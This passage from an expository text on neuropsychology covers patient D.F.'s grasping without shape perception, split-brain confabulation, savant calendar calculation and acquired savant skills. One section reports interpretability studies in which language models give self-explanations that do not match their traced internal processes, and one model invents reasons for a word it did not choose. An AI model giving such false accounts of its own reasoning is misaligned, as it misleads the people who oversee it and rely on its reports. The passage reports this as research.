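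The first sign that D.F. could use shapes she could not recognise came from a task like posting a letter, which David Milner and his colleagues devised. They set a slot at a random angle in an upright disc. The angles she reported had little or no relation to the slot's, even when she only had to hold a card at the same tilt. Yet she could put the card through the slot without difficulty. Milner (2017), in *How do the two visual streams interact with each other?*, adds that on video her hand began to turn the right way as soon as it set off, so she was not finding the angle by bumping into the disc.

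The second task used Efron blocks, which have different proportions but the same area, weight and colour. One set ran from a 5 by 5 cm square to a 10 by 2.5 cm oblong. When people reach for an object, they open their finger and thumb wider than the object, then close them. The opening is widest about three quarters of the way there. This maximum increases with the object's width, an effect researchers call grip scaling and measure as the slope of the line relating the opening to the width.

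D.F.'s slope was clearly positive when she reached for the blocks. When she had to show a block's width by holding her finger and thumb that far apart, the slope was close to zero, while healthy people were almost perfect. Movement was not the problem, since she used the same finger and thumb in both tasks and could show a width of 5 cm with her eyes closed as accurately as healthy people.

D.F. could not scale her grip to an object after a short delay. When experimenters showed her a block, took it away and asked her two seconds later to reach as though it were still there, her grip was unrelated to the block's width. Healthy people can still match their grip to the width after thirty seconds. A general memory problem does not explain her failure, since she opened her hand wider for an imaginary orange than for an imaginary strawberry. Whitwell and colleagues argue that a delayed reach has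 to rely on a memory of how the object looked, and D.F. had never seen its shape in a way she could remember.

### Two visual systems

Melvyn Goodale and David Milner built a theory on these results in 1992. They proposed that after the first stages of vision, the brain processes visual information along two main pathways. The ventral stream runs down into the temporal lobe and produces what we see, recognise and remember. The dorsal stream runs up to the back of the parietal lobe and guides movements as we make them. Scans show that D.F. lost, on both sides of the brain, an area of the ventral stream that helps other people recognise objects.

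Damage to the dorsal stream can cause optic ataxia, in which people see an object well but reach for it inaccurately. One such patient, R.V., took the same test as D.F., using smooth, pebble-like shapes. R.V. could easily tell the shapes apart, but she gripped them in the wrong places, so her fingers often slipped off. D.F. gripped the shapes securely but could not tell them apart. Each patient did well on the task the other did poorly, so a difference in one general ability to see shapes would not explain their results.

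Goodale and Milner also had evidence from healthy people. David Milner describes an experiment in which researchers used magnetic pulses to disturb either the dorsal or the ventral stream. Disturbing the dorsal stream made both immediate and delayed grasping worse, while disturbing the ventral stream made only delayed grasping worse. D.F.'s trouble with delayed grasping is what one would expect if she had lost the ventral stream.

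### How good is her grasp?

Early papers described D.F.'s grasp as normal. In 2012 Marc Himmelbach and colleagues compared her old results with those of twenty healthy people of her age. Her grip scaling with the blocks was within their range, but she was slightly but significantly worse at posting the card, and her fingers landed in less suitable places on the pebble shapes. By the criteria in the previous section, this is a strong dissociation rather than a classical one. When Whitwell and colleagues pooled several studies of the blocks, they found a modest deficit in that task too.

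Even with the correction, R.V.'s opposite results make it unlikely that D.F. was just somewhat bad at everything visual.

D.F.'s brain damage is a bigger difficulty for the theory. Scans have shown since 2003 that some of it lies in the dorsal stream. Hesse, Ball and Schenk (2014), in *Pointing in Visual Periphery*, tested whether this affects what she can do. D.F. and nine healthy women pointed at dots on a screen. When she was free to look at the dots, she was about as accurate as they were. When she had to keep her eyes on the centre, she pointed much too close to it if the dot was about 12 or 18 degrees away. Neither the hand she used nor the side the dot was on made a difference. People with optic ataxia on both sides make the same errors.

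If D.F. has optic ataxia as well as agnosia, her good grasp can't be evidence of what an intact dorsal stream does. Hesse and colleagues suggest that she relies on her remaining cues, such as the direction of her own gaze, which helps only when she can look at the target. Whitwell and colleagues reply that the damaged part of her dorsal stream guides reaching for things at the edges of vision, while another part, which other people use for grasping, is active when she picks things up. This is plausible, since another patient, M.H., has the same limited kind of trouble. But the reply complicates the theory by dividing one pathway for action into several that can fail separately.

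### Grasping at nothing

Thomas Schenk, who co-wrote the pointing study, challenged the dissociation more directly in *No dissociation between perception and action in patient DF* (2012). In his experiment D.F. saw a block in a mirror and reached behind the mirror to where it appeared to be. When there was no block there to grasp, her grip scaling disappeared. Schenk concluded that she had been relying on touch. Each time she picks up a real block she feels how wide it is, which would let her correct for her poor vision on later attempts.

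Goodale and Milner's side answered that Schenk had changed the task. People who know that there is nothing to grasp stop grasping and start pretending to, and pretending depends on the conscious perception that D.F. lacks. If this were only a way of explaining away an awkward result, it would not be worth much, but they tested it in several ways:

- They put a block behind the mirror that was always the same width, while the block in the mirror varied. Touch now gave D.F. no useful information about width, yet her grip still followed what she saw.
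- They let her pick up each block straight after she had estimated its width. Her estimates got no better.
- Whitwell, Ganel and colleagues (2015), in *Real-time vision, tactile cues, and visual form agnosia*, went back to an older task in which D.F. looked at a block and grasped an imaginary copy beside it, so that her fingers touched only the table. Her grip scaling was normal.

The first result is very hard to reconcile with Schenk's explanation. If D.F. used touch to learn how far to open her hand, a block that never changed should have taught her to open it by the same amount every time. Her skill does seem to depend on touching something at the end of the reach, as Schenk found, but probably not for the reason he gave.

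*The "What" and "How" of Pantomime Actions* (MacNeil and Enns, 2024) reviews research on mimed movements and finds growing support for the view that both the dorsal and ventral visual streams contribute to them. A failure at miming is therefore not a pure measure of damage to the ventral stream.

Schenk had also proposed a different way to divide what D.F. can and can't do. In *An allocentric rather than perceptual deficit in patient D.F* (2006), he found that she did well when a task depended on where things were relative to her hand, and badly when it depended on where they were relative to each other. *Sharing the World*, a 2025 paper on consciousness, adopts this reading and gives the example that she could judge which of two dots was nearer to her finger but not which was nearer to a cross.

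This fits poorly with a simple contrast between acting and reporting, because saying which dot is nearer is a report. It would also explain the results with the blocks, since a person can reach for a block's two edges without working out the distance between them. David Milner agrees that D.F. is bad at relations among several objects whether she is acting or judging, so the two sides agree more than their papers' titles suggest.

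None of them denies the original observation that D.F. fits her grip to the width of a real block in front of her, although her estimates of that width are no better than chance. A doctor who had only asked her about shapes would have expected her to fumble, and one who had only watched her pick things up might have thought her sight was fine. Report and skill therefore need separate tests, whichever pathway controls her grip.

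### How far the skill goes

It would be wrong, however, to credit D.F. with everything that a sighted person's grasp usually implies. David Milner lists a number of small changes that defeat her:

| D.F. can | but has trouble when |
|---|---|
| post a card through a straight slot | the card and the slot are T-shaped; about half her attempts are wrong, nearly always by about 90 degrees |
| fit her grip to the gap between two separate objects | she has to put her fingers through holes in a disc |
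| point to a light straight away | she has to wait ten seconds; her errors are then three times those of healthy people |

Her errors with the T suggest that her hand follows one edge at a time and that she can't combine two edges into a shape.

D.F. has a different limitation with tools. *Perceiving affordances and the problem of visually indiscernible kinds* notes that she can pick up an object securely but often not by the part that suits its use. A hammer, for example, is easy to grip by the wrong end. *The Role of Haptic Expectations in Reaching to Grasp* explains that people have to know what a tool is for to choose where to hold it, and that the dorsal stream can't supply this knowledge alone.

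A person can even perform and describe the action an object is used for without knowing the object's purpose. MacNeil and Enns describe F.B., a patient with damage to both temporal lobes, who could explain how to hold a clothes iron and move it back and forth, and mimed it correctly. He then guessed that the iron might be for spreading glue.

H.M.'s abilities were similarly narrow. He could not learn the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another under simple rules, though researchers had long thought that amnesic patients could learn it as a skill.

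A healthy person who can say how wide a block is can also use that information in other ways, such as choosing a box for the block or remembering its width until the next day. D.F. seems able to use the information only while she is reaching. An inability to report is therefore a reason to check how far a skill extends before relying on it, but it doesn't prove that the skill is narrow, as Stanley and Krakauer's boxer shows.

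### Wrong explanations

The patients described so far mostly had nothing to report or knew that they were guessing. People can also give a confident but false account of what they did. When H.M. took the card-sorting test in 1962, he completed all six stages in 84 cards, switching between colour, shape and number as the examiner's responses required. Afterwards he assumed that he had used one rule throughout.

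LeDoux and colleagues describe a clearer case. To treat P.S.'s epilepsy, surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of his brain. Only his left hemisphere could speak, but both could read. Michael Gazzaniga showed the words "stand up" to the right hemisphere alone, and P.S. stood up. Asked aloud why, he said, "Oh, I needed to stretch," an answer produced by his left hemisphere, which had not received the command.

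Researchers can now look for the same mismatch in language models, because they can trace some of the steps inside them. Anthropic did this with its model Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). The researchers built a more readable approximation of the network, used it to trace which internal features led to an answer, and checked the result by altering those features in the original model. When Claude added 36 and 59, they found two main lines of work going on side by side:

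1. One line estimated the rough size of the answer, somewhere in the low nineties.
2. The other worked only on the last digits. A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5.
3. Together they gave 95, the number of about the right size that ends in 5.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. Schools teach this method, and it gives 95, but the researchers had traced a different one. They suggest that Claude learned to explain addition from explanations people had written, and learned to do the sums separately, by being trained to produce the right answers.

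The patients are an imperfect comparison for Claude. P.S. gave a false reason because an operation had cut off the part of him that was speaking, whereas Claude may never have had a connection between adding and describing addition. The tracing method is also limited, and Anthropic's researchers said it gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

One wrong explanation does not show that models can never report on themselves, and experiments later in 2025 gave mixed results. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Hu and Mahowald tested 21 open models on grammar, comparing each model's answers about a sentence with the probability it assigned to that sentence. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a very similar model, whereas introspection should have made the match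 with its own probabilities closer.

Plunkett, Morris and colleagues had more success in *Self-Interpretability*. They trained models to make choices, such as which of two flats to buy, by giving different weights to features like size and price. The models saw only examples of choices, never the weights, yet they could report the weights with moderate accuracy. Further training in reporting made them more accurate, even about choices that this training had not covered.

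Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tried a more direct test in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. He recorded the pattern of activity that goes with an idea, added it to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation, and asked whether the model noticed anything unusual. Under the best conditions, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the idea in about 20% of trials, and it almost never reported one when he had added nothing. It often named the idea before it had written anything that could have revealed it.

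In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word into the model's reply and asked whether the word was intentional. The model usually answered that it was an accident. But if he had also added the matching idea to the model's earlier activity, the model was more likely to say it had meant the word, and it sometimes made up a reason for using it, much as P.S. had done when he stood up.

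## Savants from childhood: calendar calculation, drawing and memory

RG and D.F. lost abilities as adults, so their cases cannot show whether anyone could acquire one ability without another that usually goes with it. People with savant syndrome are better evidence, because most have had an unusual mix of abilities since childhood.

A savant ability is a skill far above the person's general level of functioning. The psychiatrist Darold Treffert (2013), in *Savant Syndrome*, lists five usual areas: music, art, mathematics, mechanical or spatial skills, and calendar calculation. Calendar calculation means naming the weekday of a given date, such as Tuesday for 18 September 1990. Most savants have a single skill. The English doctor John Langdon Down described ten savants in lectures in 1887, including a boy who had memorised a history of the Roman Empire and could recite it backwards. Down called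 them "idiot savants", and the term appears in the titles of older papers.

Treffert grades savants by their level of skill. Splinter skills, the most common kind, include memorising number plates or train timetables. Talented savants have a musical, artistic or other ability that stands out among their peers as well as against their own limitations. He reserves "prodigious" for the extremely rare people who would count as prodigies if they had no disability. He admits that the scale is subjective, and other researchers define the levels differently. *Savant syndrome has a distinct psychological profile in autism* (Hughes, Ward and colleagues, 2018) defines a prodigious skill as any skill beyond the abilities of the general population, a much easier standard to meet.

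### How common savant skills are

*Identification Of Exceptional Skills In Autistic Children*, from Simply Psychology, cites studies that estimate that between 10% and 63% of autistic people have savant skills. Much of the variation comes from how researchers define and count the skills. Treffert's estimate is one in ten. Hughes and colleagues cite 37%, from a 2009 study by Howlin and colleagues that used parents' reports as well as test scores.

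Daniel and Menashe (2020), in *Exploring the familial role of social responsiveness differences*, relied on parents' answers to five interview questions. Of 2,744 autistic children, 712 (26%) had at least one skill that their parents rated above both the child's general level and the normal level for the population. None of the five questions was about memory, the skill that the savants in Hughes and colleagues' study reported most often, so different questions might have given a higher figure.

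Parents and teachers may also disagree about the same child. In a 2023 study of 76 pupils at autism-specific schools in Australia, summarised by Simply Psychology, parents reported an exceptional skill in 53% of the children and teachers in 21%, and they agreed on which children had one barely more often than would be expected by chance. A psychologist who reviewed all the information judged that 29% had an exceptional skill but only 11% had a savant skill. The 11% figure is close to Treffert's one in ten, but it represents only about eight children. Neither the parents' figure nor the teachers' is clearly right, because parents see more of a child than teachers but have fewer other children to compare the child with.

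On all but the highest of these estimates, most autistic people are not savants. Treffert also thinks about half of savants are not autistic, contrary to the impression many people took from the film *Rain Man*.

### Working out a weekday

Researchers have studied calendar calculation especially closely, partly because every answer is either right or wrong. The calendar is regular enough to make the task fairly easy within a single year. To find the weekday of 25 December 2015, for example, it is enough to know that 1 March 2015 was a Sunday:

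1. March, April and May have 92 days between them, which is thirteen weeks and one day. So 1 June falls one weekday later than 1 March, on a Monday.
2. June, July and August also have 92 days, so 1 September is a Tuesday.
3. September, October and November have 91 days, exactly thirteen weeks. So 1 December is a Tuesday too.
4. Dates seven days apart share a weekday, so 8, 15 and 22 December are also Tuesdays.
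5. 25 December comes three days after the 22nd, so it is a Friday.

September and December are matching months, which means that a given date falls on the same weekday in both. March and November also match.

Finding the weekday of the same date in another year takes one more rule. An ordinary year is 52 weeks and one day, so a date moves forward one weekday each year, or two if a 29 February has come in between. Over four years the shift is five weekdays, so 25 December 2019 was a Wednesday. Over 28 years the shift is 35 weekdays, or five weeks, so the calendar repeats. Some century years, such as 1900, break the pattern because they are not leap years.

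### Rules or memory

Savants might use these regularities, or they might have memorised calendars. Few can explain what they do, so researchers look at how long they take to answer.

In 1983, O'Connor and Hermelin tested eight savants on dates from five years between 1963 and 1993 (*Idiot savant calendrical calculators*, 1984). The savants answered fastest for 1983 and were slower and less accurate for years further from it in either direction. O'Connor and Hermelin concluded that memory alone could not explain the skill. The results suggest this but don't prove it, because people may also be slower to recall calendars they have studied less.

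Priming, in which one question makes the next one easier, is a better test. Hughes and colleagues report that savants name the weekday of 1 November faster after a question about 1 March, which is in a matching month, than after one about 1 September. Someone who looked up each date separately in a memorised calendar should not benefit in this way. However, the two matching dates have the same answer, so savants may be faster simply because they are repeating a word.

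De Marco, Iavarone and Santoro (2015), in *Two Day-Date Processing Methods in an Autistic Savant Calendar Calculator*, used pairs of dates that at least partly avoid this problem. One pair, 9 May and 9 October 2001, fell on a Wednesday and a Tuesday. They tested FB, a young Italian man with Asperger syndrome and borderline intellectual functioning, who made only six errors on 492 dates. Being asked about a related date just beforehand cut his average time for future dates from 14.2 seconds to 5.3. It made no difference for past dates, which took him about two seconds.

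FB seems to have used two methods. For future dates, he told the researchers, "Every 4 years, I have to move 5 days forward." For example, he worked out 3 April 2016 from the same date in 2000, which was a Monday. Four moves of five days make 20 days, one day short of three weeks, so the answer is Sunday. For past dates, he often mentioned something that had happened that day, such as the first episode of a soap opera or his aunt getting angry because he would not eat a banana. More than a year later, the researchers asked him again about 45 dates that had brought back memories, and he gave a consistent memory for 35 of them.

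They also asked him for the dates of Easter, which depend on the moon, so the rules for weekdays don't help. He got 19 of 21 past Easters right and none of the future ones. They would not have discovered his two methods from his weekday scores alone, because he was almost perfect with both.

Other calculators work differently. In 1975, *An investigation of calendar calculating by an idiot savant* described a man whose response times did not fit any system of calculation, so rote memory and unusual concentration seemed the most likely explanation. FC, the subject of *Veridical mapping in savant abilities, absolute pitch, and synesthesia*, said he thinks of Monday as the note C, Tuesday as D and so on up to Sunday. He gave the correct weekday for 18 of 20 dates. The notes may help him keep track of the days, but they do not explain how he works out the right one.

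Even so, many savants seem to use the rules. Hermelin and O'Connor (1986), in a paper also titled *Idiot savant calendrical calculators*, reported three experiments in which every savant could use at least some of the calendar's regularities, and the more able ones could use all three kinds tested.

### Teaching the skill to other adults

Hughes and colleagues taught calendar rules to 13 autistic adults with savant skills, 10 autistic adults without them, and 35 controls with neither autism nor a savant skill. None of the savants reported that they could already calculate dates, and the three groups were equally good at adding two-digit numbers. After about 35 minutes of online training on the year 2015, everyone gave the weekdays of 40 dates.

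The savants got about 74% right, the controls 77% and the autistic adults without savant skills 58%. The differences were not statistically significant, but the two autistic groups had only 13 and 10 people, so a real difference between them could easily go undetected. The savants were clearly slower, averaging 17.8 seconds on dates that the previous question did not help with, compared with about 12 seconds for each of the other groups.

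The savants may have taken longer because they were checking their answers more carefully, as Hughes and colleagues think, or because they found the task harder. Hughes and colleagues consider the second explanation less likely because the savants and controls had done equally well at arithmetic. But adding two numbers is not much like applying rules learned a few minutes earlier, and the extra time did not make the savants any more accurate than the controls.

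The controls' score shows that ordinary adults can learn calendar calculation for a single year in about half an hour. Calendar savants are unusual in their speed and range, and perhaps in wanting to learn the skill at all. *Effective Connectivity Reveals Strategy Differences in an Expert Calculator* suggests that other people rarely have the skill because they lack the interest.

JC, a Princeton mathematics professor, had the interest and devised his own method as a teenager. Richard Cowan and Neil O'Connor compared him with savants, as Budge reports in *It will happen on the 32nd of the month*. JC was faster than all but one of six savants on twentieth-century dates, and faster than all of them on dates from 2079 to 2099. But he struggled with reversed questions, such as naming years in which 1 March falls on a Wednesday. The more able savants could list such years in order. They and JC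 had probably organised their knowledge of the calendar differently, although ordinary date questions would not have shown this.

### Why savants develop these skills

Most explanations of calendar calculation include a good deal of practice. FB was interested in studying calendars as a boy, and so were two boys aged five and six whom Cowan followed. Treffert, however, believes that most calendar savants never studied the calendar but inherited their knowledge of it, which he calls genetic memory. This is hard to accept, since the modern calendar dates only from 1582 and children see calendars everywhere. He also thinks that such abilities lie dormant in everyone, and he bases this largely on people who developed them after brain injury.

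Practice may matter, and researchers have proposed different reasons why savants do so much of it. Julia Simner and her colleagues think savants have an obsessive urge to rehearse. Francesca Happé and Pedro Vital have suggested that autistic people who take little interest in the social world have more time and attention left for other things. In a separate survey, Hughes and colleagues compared these ideas in 44 autistic savants, 36 autistic people without savant skills and 31 controls.

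If the social explanation is right, savants should have more social difficulties than other autistic people. Hughes and colleagues found no such difference. In Daniel and Menashe's much larger sample, savant children had slightly fewer difficulties, by about a tenth of a standard deviation.

There is some evidence for obsession, but it is weak. The savants scored higher than the other autistic people on only one of the four parts of the obsession questionnaire. That part covered worries and the need to get things "just right", with statements about unlucky numbers and taking a long time to dress. The two groups did not differ on fears of contamination, doubts or repeated checking. The published measures did not include hours of practice.

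The savants also reported being more sensitive to sights, sounds and other sensations, more interested in technical matters, and more inclined to look for the rules behind things.

These findings rest on what the volunteers said about themselves. They counted as savants if they thought they had a skill beyond the abilities of the general population, and nobody tested that skill. They also reported their own autism diagnoses, though research records confirmed that 77 of the 80 had reported a formal diagnosis earlier. Just over half the savants were women, whereas Treffert puts the usual ratio at four to six males for every female. Only three of the 44 savants were calendar calculators. The results may well describe autistic adults who consider themselves exceptionally talented, but it is less clear that they apply to people like FB.

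Another theory is that savants are good at seeing details because they are less distracted by the whole. Researchers can test this with Block Design, part of a standard IQ test, in which people copy a printed pattern with coloured blocks. The task is easier for anyone who can see the pattern as separate pieces. O'Connor and his colleagues gave it to ten calendar savants, whose scores were unexceptional (*Calendrical calculation and intelligence*, 2000). Hughes and colleagues also found that savants did not report a stronger preference for detail than other autistic people, but they mention an earlier experiment in which savants had an advantage once the task was engaging enough. Attention to detail may therefore help with some savant skills without explaining calendar calculation.

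A third possibility is that savants are unusually good at detecting patterns. *In Prototypical Autism, the Genetic Ability to Learn Language Is Triggered* describes children who see a limited number of calendars and grasp the laws behind them without being taught. Hughes and colleagues argue that their training experiment counts against this theory, because savants were no more accurate than anyone else. But they had told everyone the rules, so the experiment tested how well people apply regularities, not how well they find them. The two young boys are more relevant evidence. They took over ten seconds to answer and could only answer for a range of less than ten years, but Cowan found that they had detected regularities in the calendar and could use them for years they had not memorised. They were also exceptionally good at arithmetic for their age, so their talent may not have been specific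 to patterns.

Memory must play some part, and Treffert says that savant skills always come with massive memory. It does not seem to be better memory in general. Heavey, Hermelin and colleagues (2012), in *The structure of savant calendrical knowledge*, note that calendar savants are no better than comparable people at remembering words. They then asked savants to memorise lists of dates or years without calculating anything. Some lists had a hidden link that mattered to the structure of the calendar, and others did not:

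| Hidden link | Length of list | Average recalled | Average recalled from unlinked or less important lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same weekday | 8 dates | 5.9 | 3.9 |
| Leap years | 10 years | 7.8 | 6.2 |
| 28 years apart | 8 dates | 6.3 | 4.1 |

A list of Easter Sundays had no such advantage. In the 28-year experiment, the comparison dates were 11 or 17 years apart and also shared weekdays, so the savants could not have done better just by working out the weekday of each date. It seems more likely that they already knew the dates as part of a pattern. Experts in other fields also remember material from their own subject well because they have organised it, usually through study. So the savants' good memory for dates could be as much a result of their skill as a cause of it.

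### Drawing, music and famous savants

Drawing and music are harder to score than calendar calculation, but researchers have tested some musical savants. Treffert describes a 1987 experiment by Hermelin, O'Connor and Lee with five savants whose average IQ was 59. The savants did better on tests of musical invention than six children who had taken music lessons for two years but had not learned to compose or improvise. Two years later, Hermelin and her colleagues asked the savant Leslie Lemke and a professional musician to improvise on pieces by Grieg and Bartók. The researchers judged that the two performers differed more in taste and personality than in musicianship. Treffert had written in 1988 that savants were not very creative, but he changed his mind after following them for longer.

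Some people have wondered whether a skill like this depends on the disability that comes with it. The main evidence that it does comes from one autistic girl, Nadia, who drew with remarkable realism but gradually lost the ability as her language improved. Treffert says he has seen nothing similar in the many other savants he has known, and that teaching them usually helps their language and social skills as well as their talent. This is his impression as a clinician, not the result of a controlled comparison.

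The autistic artist Stephen Wiltshire, who draws extremely detailed cityscapes from memory, kept his skill into adulthood. His pictures are good evidence of his drawing ability but weaker evidence for the popular idea that he has a photographic memory, because an artist who knows how buildings look can fill in a convincing row of windows without remembering each one. Testing that idea would require comparing the drawings with the real buildings, detail by detail.

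Kim Peek, the American who inspired *Rain Man*, is famous for his memory for books. Brain scans showed that he had no corpus callosum, the main connection between the two halves of the brain, which surgeons had cut in the patient P.S. People sometimes cite this to explain his supposed ability to read two pages at once, one with each eye, but each eye sends signals to both halves, so it is a poor explanation.

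### How far the skills depend on IQ

The ten calendar savants whom O'Connor and his colleagues tested in 2000 had IQs between 50 and 97, all below the average of 100. A low IQ evidently does not prevent someone from acquiring the skill, but it is not a requirement either, since Treffert reports savants with IQs of 125 or higher. He adds that IQ tests depend heavily on language, which many autistic people find difficult. The tests may therefore underestimate some savants' general ability, and the contrast between their skill and their other abilities may be less extreme than it appears.

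In O'Connor's group, savants with higher IQs named weekdays more accurately and knew more of the calendar's regularities. The group's accuracy, speed and range of dates also correlated with their scores on Digit Symbol, a timed test of matching symbols to numbers. Treffert takes savants as evidence that people have several separate intelligences, but these results suggest that calendar skill is not completely separate from whatever IQ tests measure.

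The 1984 experiment found no relation between IQ and speed, but O'Connor and Hermelin warned that they had too few people to draw any conclusion. With eight people, a correlation has to be above about 0.7 to be statistically significant, so they could easily have missed a real one. The later study had only ten people, and significant correlations in small samples tend to be exaggerated. Its result is still the better evidence, and it agrees with the 1986 finding that the more able savants could use more of the rules.

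Larger surveys provide limited evidence. In Daniel and Menashe's sample, the savant children had an average IQ of 96 and the others 76. But children counted as savants only if they had a skill above the normal level for the population, and the skills included reading and arithmetic. Children with higher IQs are more likely to meet this criterion, so some of the gap comes from the definition. The Australian study found no link between exceptional skills and intellectual disability, but only about 22 of its children had such a skill.

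General ability therefore seems to help calendar savants but not to set them apart, since most people with much higher IQs never learn to calculate dates. The best savant in Cowan and O'Connor's comparison kept up with JC on dates as distant as the year 820,000, but this doesn't imply that he or she could also have followed JC's mathematics.

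## Savant abilities that appear after brain injury or disease

A few people seem to have gained a savant skill only after a head injury, a stroke or the start of dementia. These acquired savants are the main evidence for the idea that such skills lie dormant in everyone.

Treffert, who kept a worldwide registry of savants, writes in Scientific American's *Accidental Genius* that it listed 319 people by 2010, of whom 32, or about one in ten, were acquired savants. By 2018 there were 91 recorded acquired cases. These figures count only reported cases, so they can't show how often a brain injury produces savant abilities.

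### Jason Padgett and Orlando Serrell

In 2002 two men beat Jason Padgett, a furniture salesman, and left him with a severe concussion. By his own account in Live Science's *A Beautiful Mind*, he had never got beyond pre-algebra and had cheated his way through school. After the attack he saw movement as a series of still frames, and curves as many short straight edges. He began to draw intricate geometric figures, such as circles built from overlapping triangles. He also developed post-traumatic stress disorder and obsessive-compulsive disorder.

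In *Seeing mathematics*, Brogaard, Vanni and Silvanto (2013) report two preliminary investigations of Padgett, whom they call JP, and his synaesthesia, a condition in which one kind of experience triggers another. Some mathematical formulas make him see geometric images. During brain scans, those formulas produced more activity in parts of his left hemisphere than formulas that gave him no image. According to Live Science, the images faded or disappeared when the researchers applied magnetic pulses to the most active areas.

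This is fairly good evidence that Padgett sees what he says he sees, but it doesn't measure how good he is at mathematics. Live Science called him a "math genius" in its headline, but at first he did not understand the equations behind his drawings. A physicist who saw him drawing in a shopping mall urged him to study, and he enrolled in college. He seems to have gained a new way of seeing and a strong interest from the injury, but to have learned mathematics from courses, as other people do.

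Orlando Serrell was ten when a baseball knocked him unconscious. Treffert reports that Serrell can name the weekday of any date since then and remembers each day's weather. According to Treffert, brain scans at Columbia University confirmed that he calculates the weekdays unconsciously and has not memorised the calendar. A scan probably could not settle that. The rules of the calendar also work for dates before the accident, so someone who used them would have no reason to start there. He could not have calculated the weather either. Serrell may be more like FB, the Italian savant, who often linked past dates to events on those days.

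A better test would be to ask Serrell for the weekdays of a few hundred dates from before he was born and time his answers. Researchers could check his memory of the weather against weather records. It would still be unclear what the accident had changed, because children younger than ten have taught themselves calendar calculation without any injury.

### Painting in frontotemporal dementia

Dementia provides better evidence, because specialist clinics see many patients with the same disease. Frontotemporal dementia is a group of diseases that gradually destroy the frontal and temporal lobes, changing people's behaviour or language. For *Emergence of artistic talent in frontotemporal dementia* (1998), the neurologist Bruce Miller and his colleagues interviewed 69 patients about their visual abilities. Five had become visual artists in the early stages of the disease. In four of them, the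 damage was mainly in the front of the temporal lobes. Their visual skills had survived, but their language and social skills were severely impaired.

Unlike RG, Miller's patients took up a new activity while they were losing other abilities, so learning to paint evidently does not require intact language. But they had all grown up with language, so their cases can't show what a person could learn without ever having had it.

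The largest study is *Prevalence, Timing, and Network Localization of Emergent Visual Creativity in Frontotemporal Dementia*, by Friedberg, Pasquini and colleagues (2023). They searched the records of 689 patients seen at one San Francisco clinic since 2002 for anyone who had developed new artistic skills, begun to produce much more art, or changed style, and found 17 (2.5%). The rate was highest in the semantic variant, in which people lose their knowledge of what words and things mean, at 8 out of 120 (6.7%).

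Only eight of the 17 had no history of art. Seven had shown some interest in visual or other art before, and two were already artists whose style changed. Patients with no history of art who took it up therefore made up about 1.2% of the total.

None of the criteria required the art to be good. The patients took one test relevant to skill, which was to copy a complicated line drawing. The artists averaged 15.3 points out of 17, and 51 similar patients who had not taken up art averaged 14.6, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The test barely distinguishes excellent copies from competent ones, so it could miss real talent, but the scores give no sign that the artists had become better at drawing than other patients.

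Researchers also disagree about whether the work is creative. In *Creativity in frontotemporal dementia*, Souza, Volle and colleagues (2009) set out to test 17 patients with the frontal variant of the disease and 17 matched controls. In their full report a year later, *Poor creativity in frontotemporal dementia*, they suggested that some of these patients' deficits lead to "pseudo-creative" behaviour. These findings may not apply to patients with the semantic variant, who are the most likely to take up art.

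### New talents after head injury

In *Traumatic brain injury and neurological stealth syndromes*, Hoffmann, King and Ross (2026) studied 73 brain-injured patients referred by other doctors to a cognitive neurology clinic. They credited nine (12%) with heightened or "superlative" abilities, including visual art, poetry, stand-up comedy, fluency in five languages, music and writing made with the help of AI, and clairvoyance.

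Some of these abilities were documented, for example by artwork or published books, but others, including the clairvoyance, were reported only by the patient. Many of the patients were combat veterans with several other conditions, some had been injured decades earlier, and there was no comparison group. The 12% is therefore not an estimate of how often head injuries improve people's abilities.

Hoffmann and colleagues recognised no obvious savant syndrome in the 73 patients. If the true rate among such patients were 4%, a group of this size would have about a one in twenty chance of containing no savants. Savant syndrome is therefore unlikely to be common among them, but the rate could easily be one in a thousand.

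### Snyder's hypothesis

Allan Snyder of the University of Sydney has developed the best-known explanation of acquired savants. Snyder (2009), in *Explaining and inducing savant skills*, argues that savant skills are latent in everyone:

1. To recognise anything, the brain must first work out a lot of detail, such as the exact shape of a face or the frequency of a note.
2. Once the brain has a label for the thing, such as "dog", the label is more useful than the details. The brain therefore inhibits the details, and they don't reach awareness.
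3. This is why most adults can't draw realistically without lessons, although their brains must contain the visual information they need.
4. In savants the inhibition fails. They have "privileged access" to the less processed information and can simply read it off.
5. The left anterior temporal lobe, the front part of the temporal lobe on the left, deals with concepts and labels. Damaging it, or suppressing it for a few minutes, should therefore give other people some of the same access.

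The last step is an example of what Narinder Kapur called paradoxical functional facilitation in 1996, in which damage to one part of the brain improves what another part does. There is some evidence for this. *Mapping Neuroimaging Findings of Creativity and Brain Disease* describes patients with damage at the very front of the frontal lobes who did better on creativity tasks, while damage to the side made performance worse. Snyder mentions that people with semantic dementia are less prone to false memories.

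A patient can do better on a test after brain injury or disease without having had a hidden skill. Similarly, a tourist who can't read the street signs may notice their lettering more than a local does because the meaning doesn't distract him, even though he has no special skill with lettering.

Snyder's main argument is that savant skills can appear suddenly in people with no earlier interest or talent, and sometimes fade as they recover. He also says that the skills do not depend on active learning, but some cases fit that claim badly. Kunadia, Aughtman and colleagues (2021), in *Superlative Artistic Abilities in a Patient With Post-traumatic Brain Injury*, describe a 40-year-old man who began to paint and make music a few months after a vehicle accident. The damage included his left anterior temporal lobe, as Snyder would predict, but his painting was still improving three years later,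 as one would expect if he was learning. The report relies on the man's own account that he had never practised art before, and on his doctor's opinion that the paintings were outstanding.

Some art by dementia patients is also a problem for the hypothesis. Two of Friedberg's patients with the semantic variant sculpted animals that lacked the features of any particular species. If losing concepts gave people access to raw visual detail, these patients' animals should have been unusually specific.

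### Experiments with magnetic pulses

Snyder and his colleagues tried to produce savant skills in healthy people with repetitive transcranial magnetic stimulation, which sends magnetic pulses through the skull. Slow pulses make the area beneath them less active for a while. The researchers aimed them at the left anterior temporal lobe:

| Task | Volunteers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Draw a dog, horse or face from memory in one minute | 11 | Drawing style changed in 4 |
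| Notice a repeated word in a familiar proverb | the same 11 | 2 improved noticeably |
| Guess how many items are on a screen (50 to 150, shown for 1.5 seconds) | 12 | 10 improved just after the pulses, and 8 of them got worse again within an hour |
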